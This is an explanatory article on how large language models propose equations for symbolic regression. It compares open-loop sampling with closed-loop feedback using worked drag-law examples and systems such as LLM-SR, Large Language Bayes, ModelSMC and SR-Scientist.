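# Open-loop and closed-loop use of large language models to generate scientific hypotheses

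## How language models propose equations, and what feedback means

A large language model is a neural network trained on very large collections of text to continue whatever text it receives. Much of the training text is scientific, so the model can often take a short description of a physical, chemical or biological system and write an equation that might govern it. Since about 2024, researchers have built this ability into programs for equation discovery. The model, in the role of proposer, writes candidate equations. Separate numerical software, the evaluator, fits each candidate to measurements and scores it.

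These programs are open-loop if the proposer never receives any results from testing its proposals, and closed-loop if it receives the results of earlier tests before writing the next candidates. The terms come from control engineering, where a heater on a timer runs open loop and a heater with a thermostat runs closed loop.

### Structure and constants

The task is called symbolic regression and is older than language models. Desmond (2025), in *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length*, contrasts it with ordinary regression, in which the scientist chooses the form of the equation in advance, say a straight line, and the computer finds the constants. Symbolic regression also searches for the form, so it must find both the structure (which operations act on which variables, in what order) and the constants.

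The drag force F on an object falling through a fluid depends on its speed v. De Silva, Higdon and colleagues (2019) explain in *Discovery of Physics from Data* that drag on a sphere is proportional to v when the Reynolds number is low and roughly proportional to v² when it is higher. (The Reynolds number is a dimensionless quantity that rises with speed and size.) Three natural candidates with different structures are F = kv, F = kv² and F = kv + cv², where k and c are constants.

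An equation's constants are easier to find than its structure. Changing a constant k from 2.0 to 2.1 shifts every prediction a little, so software can adjust k in small steps that reduce the error. Desmond points out that gradient methods do not work on structure, because no small step leads from a plus sign to a multiplication sign.

Trying every possible formula is practical only for short ones. Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira (2022) did this in *Exhaustive Symbolic Regression*. They write a formula as a tree in which every operator, variable and constant is a node. The formula kv has three nodes, and kv + cv², factored as v(k + cv), has seven. With n symbols to choose from, there are nᵐ possible lists of m nodes. For one variable, a handful of operators and at most ten nodes, this naive count came to about 168 million. Only 5.2 million of those were valid formulas, and removing duplicates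 left 134,234, which is few enough for a computer to fit. But the count grows exponentially with the number of nodes. Desmond estimates that a full search to ten nodes takes about 200 CPU-hours, and that even far greater computing power would add no more than about one node. Laws with several variables and several terms are well beyond that limit.

Most programs therefore sample the space. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of formulas, alters some at random, swaps branches between others and discards those that fit the data badly. This search can miss the correct formula. Desmond reports that four of five leading programs, given 100,000 noise-free points from a bell curve, never found its seven-node formula.

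Here the language model has something to offer. It can propose structures informed by the scientific context, as *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) puts the case, where older methods search blindly through expression trees. Given the words "drag" and "speed", a model is likely to write kv and kv² within its first few attempts. A genetic algorithm that receives two unlabelled columns of numbers has to stumble on them. (The drag law is small enough for exhaustive search and needs no language model. It is here to show the mechanics.)

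### How an evaluator scores a formula

In most systems, the model writes an equation skeleton, a structure with its constants left blank. In *LLM-SR* (Shojaee, Meidani and colleagues, 2024), the skeleton is a short Python function. A standard optimiser fits the constants to minimise the error, and the score is the negative mean squared error. When the model had to supply the constants too, the normalised error on one oscillator problem rose from about 0.0000002 to 0.38.

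Suppose someone has measured the drag on a falling object, in millinewtons, at five speeds, in metres per second. The figures below are invented and follow the equation drag = 2v + v² exactly, where v is the speed. A residual is the measured drag minus the predicted drag.

| Speed v | Measured drag F | Residual of 6.09v | Residual of 1.46v² | Residual of 2v + v² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −3.1 | +1.5 | 0 |
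| 2 | 8 | −4.2 | +2.2 | 0 |
| 3 | 15 | −3.3 | +1.9 | 0 |
| 4 | 24 | −0.4 | +0.6 | 0 |
| 5 | 35 | +4.5 | −1.5 | 0 |

For the skeleton kv, least squares gives the best constant directly:

k = Σ vF / Σ v² = 335 / 55 ≈ 6.09

The same method gives 1.46 for kv². For kv + cv² it returns k = 2 and c = 1.

To compare fits across problems with different units, researchers divide the squared error by the spread of the data. This is the normalised mean squared error, or NMSE:

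NMSE = Σ (predicted − measured)² / Σ (measured − mean)²

A score of 0 is perfect, and a score of 1 is no better than always predicting the mean. The denominator here is 654, so the linear candidate scores 58.5/654, or 0.09. The quadratic candidate scores 0.02, and the two-term law scores 0.

These scores rank the candidate equations but don't show what is wrong with the low-scoring ones. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RISR*, argue more generally that two equations with similar overall error can need quite different corrections, and that the residuals contain information missing from a single score. They distinguish two ways of using this information. One is to look for a function that resembles the residuals and add it to the equation. The other is to divide each residual by the prediction and look for a factor to multiply the equation by.

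Dividing the residuals of 6.09v by its predictions gives −0.51, −0.34, −0.18, −0.01 and +0.15, which rise in equal steps as the speed does. So the missing factor is a straight line in v, and multiplying that by v gives kv + cv². That form can't be worked out from the number 0.09. The residuals of 1.46v² are positive at low speeds and negative at the top, which is the pattern a missing term in v would leave.

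Every score depends on both the equation's skeleton and how well its constants were fitted. If the optimiser stops at a poor set of constants, a correct skeleton can score as badly as a wrong one. Bartlett and colleagues restarted their optimiser from up to 30 random positions for this reason.

### Degrees of feedback

*LLM-SRBench* (Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 239 equation-discovery problems, defines the task using a context C, which describes the problem and its variables, and data D. The goal is to find a hypothesis h, an equation that accounts for D and makes sense given C. Here, π(h | …) denotes the probability that the model produces h when its prompt contains whatever follows the bar. Systems differ in what they include in the prompt.

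In data-blind proposal it is the context alone:

h ~ π(h | C)

Suppose a prompt describes a body falling through a fluid and asks for drag as a function of speed, but leaves out the measurements 3, 8, 15, 24 and 35. The model might answer kv² most of the time, because that is the usual textbook law for everyday objects. "Blind" means that the proposer works without the data, though the evaluator still uses it. In the data-blind baseline of LLM-SRBench, the model writes five equation skeletons without any measurements, and the evaluator fits their constants to the data.

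Data can also go into the prompt once:

h ~ π(h | C, D)

Given the table, a model could divide each force by its speed, get 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, recognise v + 2, and write 2v + v² at the first attempt. This is still open loop, because no candidate has been tested. Some older systems work this way without the context. *SymbolicLM* (2026) describes a line of neural networks that learn from synthetic examples to turn a set of numbers straight into a formula.

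Generate-and-select draws many proposals and lets the evaluator choose:

h₁, …, h_N ~ π(h | C), independently; keep the hᵢ with the best score on D

The prompt may include the data here too. Each draw comes from the same distribution, regardless of how earlier draws scored, so this is independent sampling, also called best-of-N. If one draw produces the right skeleton with probability q, N draws include it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ, which is 63% for q = 1% and N = 100. If q is zero, drawing more samples does not help. For the falling object, fifty proposals might contain kv twenty times, kv² twenty-five times and kv + cv² five times. The evaluator fits them all and keeps kv + cv², and the language model plays no part in the choice.

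The loop closes when results enter the prompt:

hₜ₊₁ ~ π(h | C, Hₜ), where Hₜ = {(h₁, r₁), …, (hₜ, rₜ)}

Hₜ is the history of tested candidates, and each r is the evaluator's report on one of them, such as a score, a list of residuals, or only a place in a ranking. The proposal can also be conditioned on the data. Now the model writes kv, the evaluator returns 0.09, and the next proposal depends on that result. The score alone does not show what to change, but the model could infer the missing factor from the residual column.

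Some systems revise a single candidate based on its results (refinement). Others, such as LLM-SR, keep an archive of scored candidates and ask the model to vary or combine a few of them (evolutionary search). Prompts often combine several kinds of information. In *Language models guide symbolic equation discovery by controlling search*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) give their model the task context, a small snapshot of the data, summary statistics for each column, a memory of earlier results and a review of the previous candidates. The model then steers a conventional symbolic-regression program rather than writing the final equation itself.

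Results can also change the model. *SymbolicLM* trains its proposer with a reinforcement-learning method that samples a group of answers to the same problem and makes the better-scoring ones more probable, which changes the distribution π. If the training problems are other equations, though, the retrained model still has no results about the falling object, and its first proposal is again a draw given C and D. The loop was closed during training, but for the new problem it is open until a test result comes back.

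In everything so far, someone else collected the dataset D. A system that also chooses the next measurement runs an experiment loop. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) makes the same distinction, between refining hypotheses on a dataset gathered beforehand and letting the hypotheses guide what to measure. For the falling object, such a system could usefully request a measurement at 10 m/s, where 1.46v² predicts 146 millinewtons and 2v + v² predicts 120.

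### Two cases that are easy to misfile

Generate-and-select relies heavily on data, but it is open loop because the results of selection never return to the model that proposes the equations. For example, *Dictionaries, Not Darwin* (Li, 2026) draws 100 independent proposals from a fixed prompt, splits them into their additive terms, and pools these with some generic ones. A program then searches for the combination of at most six terms that best fits the training data. If one proposal were kv and another kv², the search could assemble kv + cv², an equation the model never wrote.

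A closed loop uses data to choose among candidates and returns results to the model, while data-blind proposal does neither. If a study compares the two and the closed loop does better, the improvement may come from how candidates were chosen rather than from the feedback.

The opposite confusion arises with models that can run code, where a closed loop can look open. *SR-Scientist* (Xia, Sun and Liu, 2025) gives a model a code interpreter and lets it work for up to 25 turns in one run. The model can submit a skeleton, receive the fitted error, inspect the residuals and submit another skeleton. This is a closed loop, even though the user sends one prompt and gets back one equation. A loop is closed if the result of testing a candidate enters the text from which the model continues, regardless of the number of prompts.

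A model can run code without closing the loop. In *Programmatic Context Augmentation for LLM-based Symbolic Regression* (2026), the model proposes equations and, as a separate job, writes data-analysis code to extract useful signals from the dataset. Computing F/v is analysis because it gives the model a more legible version of D, whereas fitting kv and printing the residuals tests an equation. Some calculations do both. Computing F/v² gives 3, 2, 1.67, 1.5 and 1.4, which also tests kv², since the ratio would be constant if that equation were true. A reader needs a log of what the model ran to settle such cases.

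### Why a good fit does not show that the law is right

Another candidate for the five measurements is the power law 2.57v^1.62. It fits every point to within 0.45 millinewtons, and its NMSE is 0.0005. With measurement errors of half a millinewton, it could not be distinguished from the true law using these data. Preferring simpler formulas would not help, because the power law has two constants, as the true law does, and fewer nodes. More elaborate formulas fit even better. Desmond notes that a polynomial of degree N − 1 passes through any N points, so a quartic would fit these five forces exactly, whatever their values.

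In *Data-driven discovery of governing differential equations across physical systems*, Lou, Xu and colleagues (2026) call finding governing equations from data a highly ill-posed problem, because different equations can produce behaviour that no observer could distinguish over a finite time, particularly when measurements are noisy or incomplete. Bartlett and colleagues found this ambiguity in real data. They fitted formulas to measurements of the universe's expansion, and about 40 did better than the Friedmann equation, the standard law, on a measure that combines accuracy with simplicity. They concluded only that these data do not uniquely favour the standard account.

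One remedy is to test the equation on data from outside the range of conditions used to fit it. Such data are called out-of-domain, while test data from within that range are called in-domain. At 10 m/s, the power law predicts 107 millinewtons but the true value is 120, so a measurement there would reveal the error. *A Neural-Guided Dynamic Symbolic Network for Exploring Mathematical Expressions from Data* (2023) applies this idea to real falling balls, fitting equations to the first two seconds of each record and testing them on the rest. In the synthetic part of LLM-SRBench, Shojaee and colleagues generate 5,000 evenly spaced points per problem and hold back the last 500.

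A formula can fit the data almost perfectly and still predict poorly just outside the range of that data. In the LLM-SR experiments, the formula that the genetic-programming system PySR found for one oscillator had a normalized mean squared error (NMSE) of 0.0009 in-domain and 0.31 out-of-domain.

An out-of-domain test covers only the new range it samples. De Silva and colleagues worked with balls dropped from a bridge about 35 metres high, none of which seems to have reached terminal velocity before landing. They warn that measurements from one regime of falling may not yield a model that holds in others. The drag coefficient of a sphere drops steeply at high enough Reynolds numbers, so a formula like kv + cv² could pass a test at twice the original speed but fail at twenty times the original speed.

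Benchmarks can check the form directly because their makers know the true equation. Symbolic accuracy is the share of problems in which the proposed equation has the same form as the true one. In LLM-SRBench, software replaces the constants with placeholders, then another language model, GPT-4o, judges whether the forms match. It agreed with human judges on 94.6% of 130 sampled problems. GPT-4o is instructed to decide whether any values of the constants would make the two expressions equal. Read literally, this test accepts equations with extra terms. For example, kv + cv² + dv³ matches kv + cv² because d can be zero.

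Even under this fairly generous test, an equation can fit the data closely without having the right form. With GPT-3.5 as its proposer, LLM-SR had a symbolic accuracy of zero on the benchmark's chemistry problems, yet its median NMSE was 0.00003, and on half of the problems its equation came within 10% of the true value at every test point.

Shojaee and colleagues found that higher symbolic accuracy went with lower out-of-domain error across methods and models. This is useful because scientists in a real investigation don't already know the correct equation, so they can't measure symbolic accuracy. Out-of-domain error is the nearest substitute they can measure.

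## The case for open-loop proposal

An open-loop system relies on what the language model learned in training. If the prompt mentions drag, the model starts from the few equations for it that physicists have used. Much of the narrowing of candidates therefore happens before any of them is tested against data, which leaves less for feedback to add. Training narrows the candidates a lot for textbook physics, but how much it helps with an unfamiliar system is an empirical question.

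Open-loop sampling is also fast, because no proposal has to wait for another's score and a computer can generate many at once. Domke (2025), in *Large Language Bayes*, drew 1,024 statistical models from a single prompt in 10 to 15 minutes on one graphics processor. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, searched for programs that improve mathematical bounds, a task related to equation discovery. Independent sampling took one to three hours per problem, while the evolutionary system ShinkaEvolve took about ten. Open-loop prompts also stay short, whereas putting earlier programs into the prompt made each new program more expensive. Only a comparison at equal total cost can show whether the cheaper samples give equally good results.

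The evaluator alone chooses among the candidates. This works as long as its scores are reliable, but when they are based on little data, the highest-scoring of many candidates is partly lucky. Gideoni and colleagues saw this when searching for "scaffolds", programs that chain several model calls to answer a question. They selected scaffolds using about 100 competition problems. On the next year's problems, accuracy fell by more than 10% for the scaffolds found by every automated search, including independent sampling, and by about 5% for simple hand-designed majority votes.

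### The arithmetic of independent sampling

The best-of-N formula follows from multiplying the chances of a miss. If one proposal has the right skeleton with probability p, all N independent draws miss with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, so:

P(at least one hit) = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

For p = 0.01 and N = 100, this gives the 63% mentioned earlier. For p = 0.0001 and N = 1,000, it gives 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10%, so the second search succeeds less than a sixth as often even though it draws ten times as many samples.

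When p is small, (1 − p)ᴺ is close to e^(−pN), so only the product of p and N matters. A prompt that makes the right form ten times more likely therefore improves the chance of success about as much as taking ten times as many samples. A 95% chance of success takes about 3/p samples, which is 299 for p = 0.01 and nearly 30,000 for p = 0.0001.

Using the average p across many problems can overstate how many of them repeated draws will solve. Suppose p is 2% on half the problems in a benchmark and zero on the rest. The average is 1%, which implies that 100 draws will solve 63% of the problems. They will solve only 43%, and no number of draws will solve more than half. The formula also treats a problem as solved once the right skeleton appears, but the evaluator must still score that skeleton above rivals such as the power law that nearly matched the drag data.

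### What earlier candidates do to later ones

In a closed loop, the chance that a proposal is right changes from draw to draw. If p₁, p₂, …, p_N are the chances that each proposal is right given that all earlier ones missed, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_N). Feedback helps only if it raises the later values above p, the chance that a fresh draw is right. It can also lower them when new proposals stay too close to a failed candidate in the prompt.

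*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) measures this anchoring in small code-writing models. When the prompt included the model's own failed program, the share of retries that were nearly identical to the previous attempt rose from 2–14% to 33–68%. The harm was smaller for the larger models, whose failed first attempts were better starting points, so the result may not carry over to much larger ones. Anchoring hurts when the right law has a different shape from the first guess, but sometimes a small edit is correct, such as changing kv to kv + cv² for the falling object.

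A poor starting point can have the same effect. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve on the problem of packing circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. All three runs reached the best score from a nearly empty starting program, but only one of three did from a more elaborate program that arranged the circles in rings. When a description of good and bad solutions was added to the prompt, all three runs from the elaborate program reached the best score. Three runs are a small sample, but they show how a plausible first candidate can hold back a search.

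### Many samples, few ideas

Independent samples avoid anchoring, but they often repeat one another. In the earlier example, fifty proposals for the drag law contained only three formulas, one of which appeared just five times. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) measures such repetition by the number of equally common items that would give the same entropy (a measure of spread). By that measure, the fifty proposals are equivalent to about 2.6 equally common formulas. The paper also reports 300 independently sampled research directions, each combining three topics. Claude, Anthropic's language model, included the same topic in 42.67% of its combinations.

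The formula still holds when the language model repeats itself, because the draws are still independent. But repetition can lower p, because any probability the model gives to a favourite form is unavailable to the others. In *GuidedSampling*, Handa, Parmar and colleagues (2025) drew 1,000 solutions to one mathematics problem. Of these, 892 used the same inequality, which consistently led to a wrong answer, and only 108 took any other approach.

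In their open-loop remedy, the language model first lists different concepts that might help, with access to its earlier suggestions but not to test results. It then writes several solutions for each concept. On the same problem, the favoured inequality appeared in only 77 of 1,000 solutions. Across four benchmarks, the share of problems solved by at least one of 50 samples rose by about 21.6% on average.

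The method can also lower p. Suppose a relevant concept makes a correct solution five times as likely, and irrelevant concepts never lead to one. Then p rises by half if 30% of the listed concepts are relevant, but falls by half if only 10% are. Handa and colleagues note that the small model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct had difficulty producing useful concepts for programming problems.

### Weighting candidates instead of picking one

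Picking the single best candidate discards the runners-up, even when they fit the data almost as well. Domke developed a Bayesian alternative. The user describes a problem in plain language and names the quantity to predict. A language model, Llama-3.3-70B, writes about a thousand candidate models in Stan, a programming language for statistics. Each candidate specifies how the data could have arisen and which values of its unknown constants are plausible in advance (the prior). The prompt contains no measurements, so the proposal is data-blind.

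Separate software then fits each candidate and estimates its marginal likelihood, L. This is the probability of the observed data under that candidate, averaged over the constants that its prior allows. The final prediction is a weighted average:

prediction = Σ wᵢ × (prediction of candidate i), where wᵢ = Lᵢ / (L₁ + … + L_N)

A form that the language model generates ten times counts ten times in the sum, so the model's probability of generating each form acts as a prior over forms.

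Suppose kv and kv² are the only candidates for the falling object, with measurement errors of about 1 millinewton and the same broad prior on k. The squared errors add up to 59 for the linear form and 13 for the quadratic. The quadratic's marginal likelihood is therefore more than a billion times larger, so averaging the two forms is practically the same as using kv² alone.

Domke tested the method on five newly invented problems, so the language model could not have memorised the answers. In one, a user had recorded 22 days of weather, 8 of them wet, including the last three. Many candidates treated the days as independent and put the chance of rain near 36%. Others let each day depend on the one before and put it at about 67%. The unweighted average was 57%, but weighting raised it to 79% because nearly all the weight went to a single candidate with longer-lasting weather patterns.

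Another problem was to estimate how the density of gold varies along a rod. Only 71 of 16,384 candidates ran successfully on the larger dataset, but the weighted prediction came close to the true density and was clearly more accurate than the unweighted average. Weighting had no obvious advantage on two other problems, which involved opinion polls and city temperatures.

The rod example shows that a candidate can predict well without finding the law. The true density followed a formula with a sine and a square in it, but the winning candidate was a flexible smooth curve that could have fitted many other densities, so it failed as a way to find the equation.

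Domke also derives the number of samples the method needs, which grows with the mismatch between the forms that the language model tends to write and the forms that the data support. If the data support only one form, and the model writes it with probability p, the number is proportional to 1/p, as it is for best-of-N.

The weights are less reliable than the theory behind them. In one test, a newly minted coin had landed heads 14 times in 20. Two candidates received weights of about 0.036 each, while several hundred similar ones received about 0.0032 each and together outweighed them. Both kinds assume a coin very close to fair, and a direct calculation gives marginal likelihoods of about 0.039 and 0.037, so the elevenfold gap in weight must come from the estimation method. Omitting the constants that normalise the two priors would produce a tenfold gap.

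*Large Language Bayes Is Not Reparameterisation-Invariant* (Xu, 2026) reports another distortion: the same statistical model, written in two mathematically equivalent ways, received weights that differed by a factor of 1.9 on a standard dataset of eight schools and 8.9 on a synthetic one with 64 groups. Xu proposes rewriting each candidate in several equivalent forms, checking that they match, and keeping the best estimate. An error of this size can reverse the ranking of two candidates with similar weights, but it would not matter in the drag example, where the odds are a billion to one.

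### A related method that closes the loop

*A Probabilistic Framework for LLM-Based Model Discovery* (Wahl, Schenk and colleagues, 2026) also weights candidates by marginal likelihood, but its method, ModelSMC, returns results to the proposer. In its standard setting, ModelSMC keeps a population of 50 simulator programs and runs for 15 rounds. When a few programs hold most of the weight, it copies those and drops weak ones. It then leaves each program unchanged with probability 0.8 and otherwise uses a language model to write a new version, before weighting the programs again.

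ModelSMC feeds results back to the language model at the rewriting step. The prompt contains up to three ancestors of the program being rewritten, each with a critique that a language model wrote from the numerical scores. ModelSMC is therefore a closed loop, even though it uses the same weighting rule as *Large Language Bayes*.

In one check without a language model or feedback, Wahl and colleagues drew replacements at random from 20 fixed candidates. The true candidate came to fill about 80% of the population, close to the maximum the settings allow. This supports the part of the method that open-loop systems share, because it shows that weighting can find the right candidate once it is in the pool.

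The full system also proposed sensible mechanisms. After researchers removed a hormone mechanism from a published kidney model, ModelSMC used 40 measurements to propose replacements close to the original. For recordings of real neurons, it repeatedly added a slow potassium current to the standard model.

In these experiments, every version with a language model received feedback, so this does not test open-loop proposal directly. The experiments do compare breadth with depth, and depth looks better. A single program revised 150 times in a row had a better median score than the full population on all three tasks. On the neuron task, with the number of new programs held at about 150, five programs over 150 rounds scored 248 and 150 programs over five rounds scored 267 (lower is better). The uncertainty ranges overlap, so this is only weak evidence.

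### The missing hypothesis

The main objection to open-loop proposal is that selecting and weighting forms cannot add one that nobody proposed. Yuh, Park and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* that collecting more data cannot add it either. Wahl and colleagues' proof that the method converges on the right answer assumes that the language model can produce every form the data might support. Nobody can formally check this assumption. If it is false, the method converges on the best of the forms the model can produce.

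This may not be apparent from the weights. Bhide, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings*, see no reason to expect a language model's candidates to include the true model. They applied Domke's method to losses from hurricanes, floods and wildfires in US counties. In each case one candidate took at least 99.8% of the weight. Even a weight that high shows only that the candidate beat the others in the pool.

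Their alternative, called stacking, chooses the weights that best predict held-out data. It spread the weight over two or three candidates and predicted about as well. Stacking can sometimes approximate a missing law. If the pool for the falling object contains only the fitted forms 6.09v and 1.46v², giving them weights of one third and two thirds yields 2.03v + 0.97v², which is almost the true equation. This works only because the true law is a sum of forms already in the pool. No weighted average of kv and kv² will produce the sudden fall in a sphere's drag at high speed.

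Defenders of open-loop proposal reply that the remedy is to raise p with a stronger language model or a wider prompt. Wahl and colleagues also expect better models, specialised training and access to relevant literature to improve the proposals. Gideoni and colleagues have some direct evidence on prompts from the circle-packing problem. Independent sampling with a minimal prompt reached a score of 2.632. When they added a function that computes the largest possible radii for given centres, 1,000 samples reached 2.63598, the same score as ShinkaEvolve.

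In that case, people already knew what would help. With an unknown law, they may not know what to add, and they can't measure p in advance, though they can put a rough upper limit on it afterwards. If none of 1,000 draws fits to within the measurement error, p is probably below 0.003, and changing the prompt makes more sense than drawing another thousand. But if a scientist rewrites the prompt after seeing which equations failed and how, the loop is no longer open, because the results have reached the proposer through the scientist.

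## The case for returning results to the model

An open-loop search has to get the whole law right in one proposal, whereas a closed loop can build it in stages. Suppose a law has two unfamiliar terms, and a language model independently includes each in a proposal with probability 0.05. One proposal contains both with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, so independent sampling needs 1/0.0025 = 400 proposals on average.

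A loop that can recognise the first term when it appears can keep it and search only for the second. Each term takes an average of 1/0.05 = 20 proposals to find, for a total of 40. This assumes that one particular term has to come first. If either can come first, the average total falls to about 30. For a 95% chance of success, the loop needs 93 proposals, compared with about 1,200 for independent sampling.

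The saving comes from the second stage. Once the first term is in place, the chance that the next proposal completes the law rises from 0.0025 to 0.05. With k terms, independent sampling needs (1/p)ᵏ proposals and the loop needs k/p, which for three terms is 8,000 versus 60. For two familiar terms, each of which the model includes half the time, both methods need about four proposals. The argument for feedback is therefore strongest for laws that the model is unlikely to recall.

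An open-loop system can get some of this saving too. If the terms are added together, a program can collect them from separate proposals and combine them, as *Dictionaries, Not Darwin* does. After about 30 draws, each term will have appeared in at least one proposal. Pooling terms does not help when the unfamiliar parts are multiplied together or one is nested inside the other, because a single proposal then has to contain both.

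### When partial success does not show in the score

The figure of 40 depends on the score improving when the search has found only one of the law's two terms. This holds for the drag data, where the law is kv + cv². Predicting the mean gives an NMSE of 1, while kv alone gives 0.09 and kv² alone gives 0.02.

When a law is a product, a proposal with only one of its factors may fit the data no better than a proposal with neither. For example, if the law is y = xz and it is measured at the four combinations of x = ±1 and z = ±1, the best fit of the form kx has k = 0 and an NMSE of 1, and so does the best fit of the form kz. The closed loop therefore can't identify a correct factor to keep, and it needs 400 proposals, as many as the open loop.

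A misleading score does more damage than an uninformative one. Suppose the model often writes a wrong term that fits better than either correct term alone. The loop will probably adopt it within a few proposals, and later proposals will build on it. If the chance of writing the full law then falls below 0.0025, the loop does worse than independent sampling. For the falling object, the power law 2.57v^1.62 is such a term. Its NMSE is 0.0005, compared with 0.02 for kv², so a search that keeps only its best candidate would discard kv², which lacks only one term of the full law. With measurement errors of half a millinewton, no later candidate could improve on the power law by more than the noise.

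*Beyond Equation Search* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Copernicus's Sun-centred model, which at first predicted the planets no better than the Earth-centred models of its time. The model correctly placed the Sun at the centre but had the wrong orbits, and its fit improved only when Kepler used Tycho Brahe's observations to revise their shapes. Before then, ranking astronomical models by error would have given no reason to keep the Copernican one.

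Their system, SCOPE, keeps explanations separate from equations for this reason. Several language-model agents each maintain a conjecture consisting of a mechanism, testable predictions and a family of possible equations. A conventional search fits the equations, and if the fit is poor, an agent can change the equation without abandoning the mechanism. A protection that takes fewer resources is to keep many candidates at once, including some that are not currently the best.

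### LLM-SR, step by step

LLM-SR takes a less resource-intensive approach. Shojaee and colleagues built it in 2024 on GPT-3.5 and Mixtral-8x7B, so its scores are out of date, but later systems still reuse its components and use it as a baseline. One of its test problems was to find the growth rate of *E. coli* from the population density B, the nutrient concentration S, the temperature T and the pH.

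The first prompt contains a short description of the problem, the code that will score the answers, and a starting program. For the bacteria, this program multiplies each of the four variables by an unknown constant, then adds the results and a fifth constant. The prompt then gives the heading of a second function, labelled as an improved version of the first, and the model must write the body. Biologists usually multiply separate factors for density, nutrients, temperature and pH, so the starting program has the wrong form and the model must replace it rather than adjust it.

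The model writes four skeletons per prompt as Python functions, each with at most ten constants. LLM-SR runs them and discards any that crash, use more than two gigabytes of memory or take more than 30 seconds. An optimiser then fits the constants. LLM-SR uses BFGS for small skeletons, which estimates the curvature of the error to choose its steps, and Adam for larger ones, which takes many small steps down the gradient. The score s is the negative mean squared error, so 0 is perfect.

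LLM-SR stores its programs in ten populations, called islands, which all begin with the same program. A new program joins the island that supplied the examples in its prompt, but only if it beats the best score there. Every four hours, LLM-SR empties the five worst islands and restarts each with the best program from a surviving island. If a wrong formula takes over one island, the other islands can therefore still develop different ones, at least until the next reset.

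To build the next prompt, LLM-SR picks an island at random, groups its programs by score, and chooses a group by Boltzmann sampling:

Pᵢ = exp(sᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ)

Here sᵢ is the score of group i, and the temperature τ controls how strongly the choice favours good scores. Suppose an island has three groups, with scores of −0.01, −0.05 and −0.20, and τ is 0.1:

exp(−0.1) = 0.905, exp(−0.5) = 0.607, exp(−2) = 0.135, which sum to 1.647

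The probabilities of taking an example from the best, middle and worst groups are 0.905/1.647 = 55%, 37% and 8%. At τ = 0.05 they would be 68%, 31% and 1.5%.

The temperature τ falls from 0.1 towards zero as an island fills up to 10,000 programs, but in practice it barely changes. A run of about 2,500 prompts produces about 10,000 skeletons, or about 1,000 per island. Even if LLM-SR kept them all, τ would fall only to 0.09.

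Units matter much more, because the published formula uses the raw squared error. In millinewtons, the scores of kv, kv² and the true drag law are −11.7, −2.6 and 0, and LLM-SR would choose the true law practically every time. In newtons, the squared errors are a million times smaller, so each law would have a probability of one third. With the same history, the choice of units can therefore make the search greedy or almost random, unless someone rescales the data first.

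Within the chosen group, LLM-SR is more likely to sample shorter programs. It puts two of the sampled programs into the next prompt, the model writes four more, and the cycle repeats.

### Other ways to close the loop

LLM-SR gives its model feedback mainly through selection, by showing it the programs that did well. In *In-Context Symbolic Regression*, Merler, Haitsiukevich and colleagues (2024) gave their model more information, with a prompt that contained up to 40 of the data points and the five best formulas so far, each with its score. They left out the scientific context, so the model, Llama 3 8B, had to work from the numbers. It wrote a set of starting formulas, then revised them for up to 50 rounds, with five new formulas per round. A least-squares program fitted the constants.

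They also changed the score to discourage long formulas:

r = 1/(1 + NMSE) + λ exp(−C/30)

C is the number of nodes in the formula, and λ sets the weight of simplicity. NMSE here divides by the sum of the squared measurements rather than by their spread. The second term adds 0.79λ to the score of a formula with 7 nodes and 0.51λ to the score of one with 20. On four standard benchmarks, the method matched the accuracy of the best competitor, uDSR, with formulas averaging 6.7 nodes instead of 20. The simplicity term makes it harder for a complicated wrong formula to replace a short correct one, though it would not have removed the power law for drag.

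The Scientific Generative Agent (SGA) handles laws whose output nobody has measured. In *LLM and Simulation as Bilevel Optimizers*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) used it to find how a material's internal stress depends on its deformation, given only a recording of moving particles. Since there are no stress measurements to check a proposed equation against, SGA simulates the material with that equation and compares the resulting motion with the recording. The simulation is differentiable, so SGA can compute how a small change in each of the equation's constants would alter the motion, and use gradient steps to fit them.

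The model then receives the loss curve from this fitting and the simulated particle paths, along with the five best earlier proposals. In each of five rounds, it writes 4 proposals at a low sampling temperature, which keeps them close to earlier ones, and 12 at a high temperature, which makes them vary more. Ma and colleagues found that the low-temperature proposals often repeated earlier solutions and that the high-temperature ones were often invalid.

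On one material, the final error was 0.00005 with this mixture, 0.003 with bold proposals alone, and 90 without the inner fitting of constants. Most of SGA's advantage over other systems in these tests therefore comes from fitting the constants properly, which an open-loop system can also do.

*Symbolic Regression with a Learned Concept Library* (Grayeli, Sehgal and colleagues, 2024) introduces LaSR, which gives a language model written lessons from earlier results. LaSR builds on the genetic-programming system PySR, replacing a small share of its random changes to formulas, typically 1%, with calls to the model. After each round, the model is also given the best and worst formulas and writes a short statement of what the good ones have in common. These statements, called concepts, go into a library that later calls use.

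While searching for the formula for a dipole's electric field, LaSR generated an early concept that good formulas contained functions such as the sine, which it linked to waves and periodic phenomena. The concept was useful because the formula does contain a sine and a cosine. The explanation was wrong, though, because the field depends on an angle, not on waves. Grayeli and colleagues acknowledge that a concept can improve the search and still mislead a scientist who reads it. Removing the concept library slowed the search, and hiding the variables' names hurt it substantially.

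Other systems give the language model a less direct role in producing formulas. In *Discovery of Interpretable Physical Laws in Materials via Language-Model-Guided Symbolic Regression* (2026), the model reads the fitting errors from earlier rounds and chooses the variables, maximum formula size and number of generations for PySR's next run.

All the 2024 systems follow a fixed cycle written by their designers, whereas SR-Scientist (2025) leaves the order of work to the model. Xia and colleagues give the model two tools and a target error. One tool runs any code the model writes to analyse the data. The other takes an equation skeleton, fits the constants with BFGS and reports the error. After at most 25 turns, SR-Scientist clears the conversation to keep it within the model's input limit. It then starts again with the best equations found so far, and sets a stricter target if the model met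 the last one. Forty such rounds make about 1,000 model calls.

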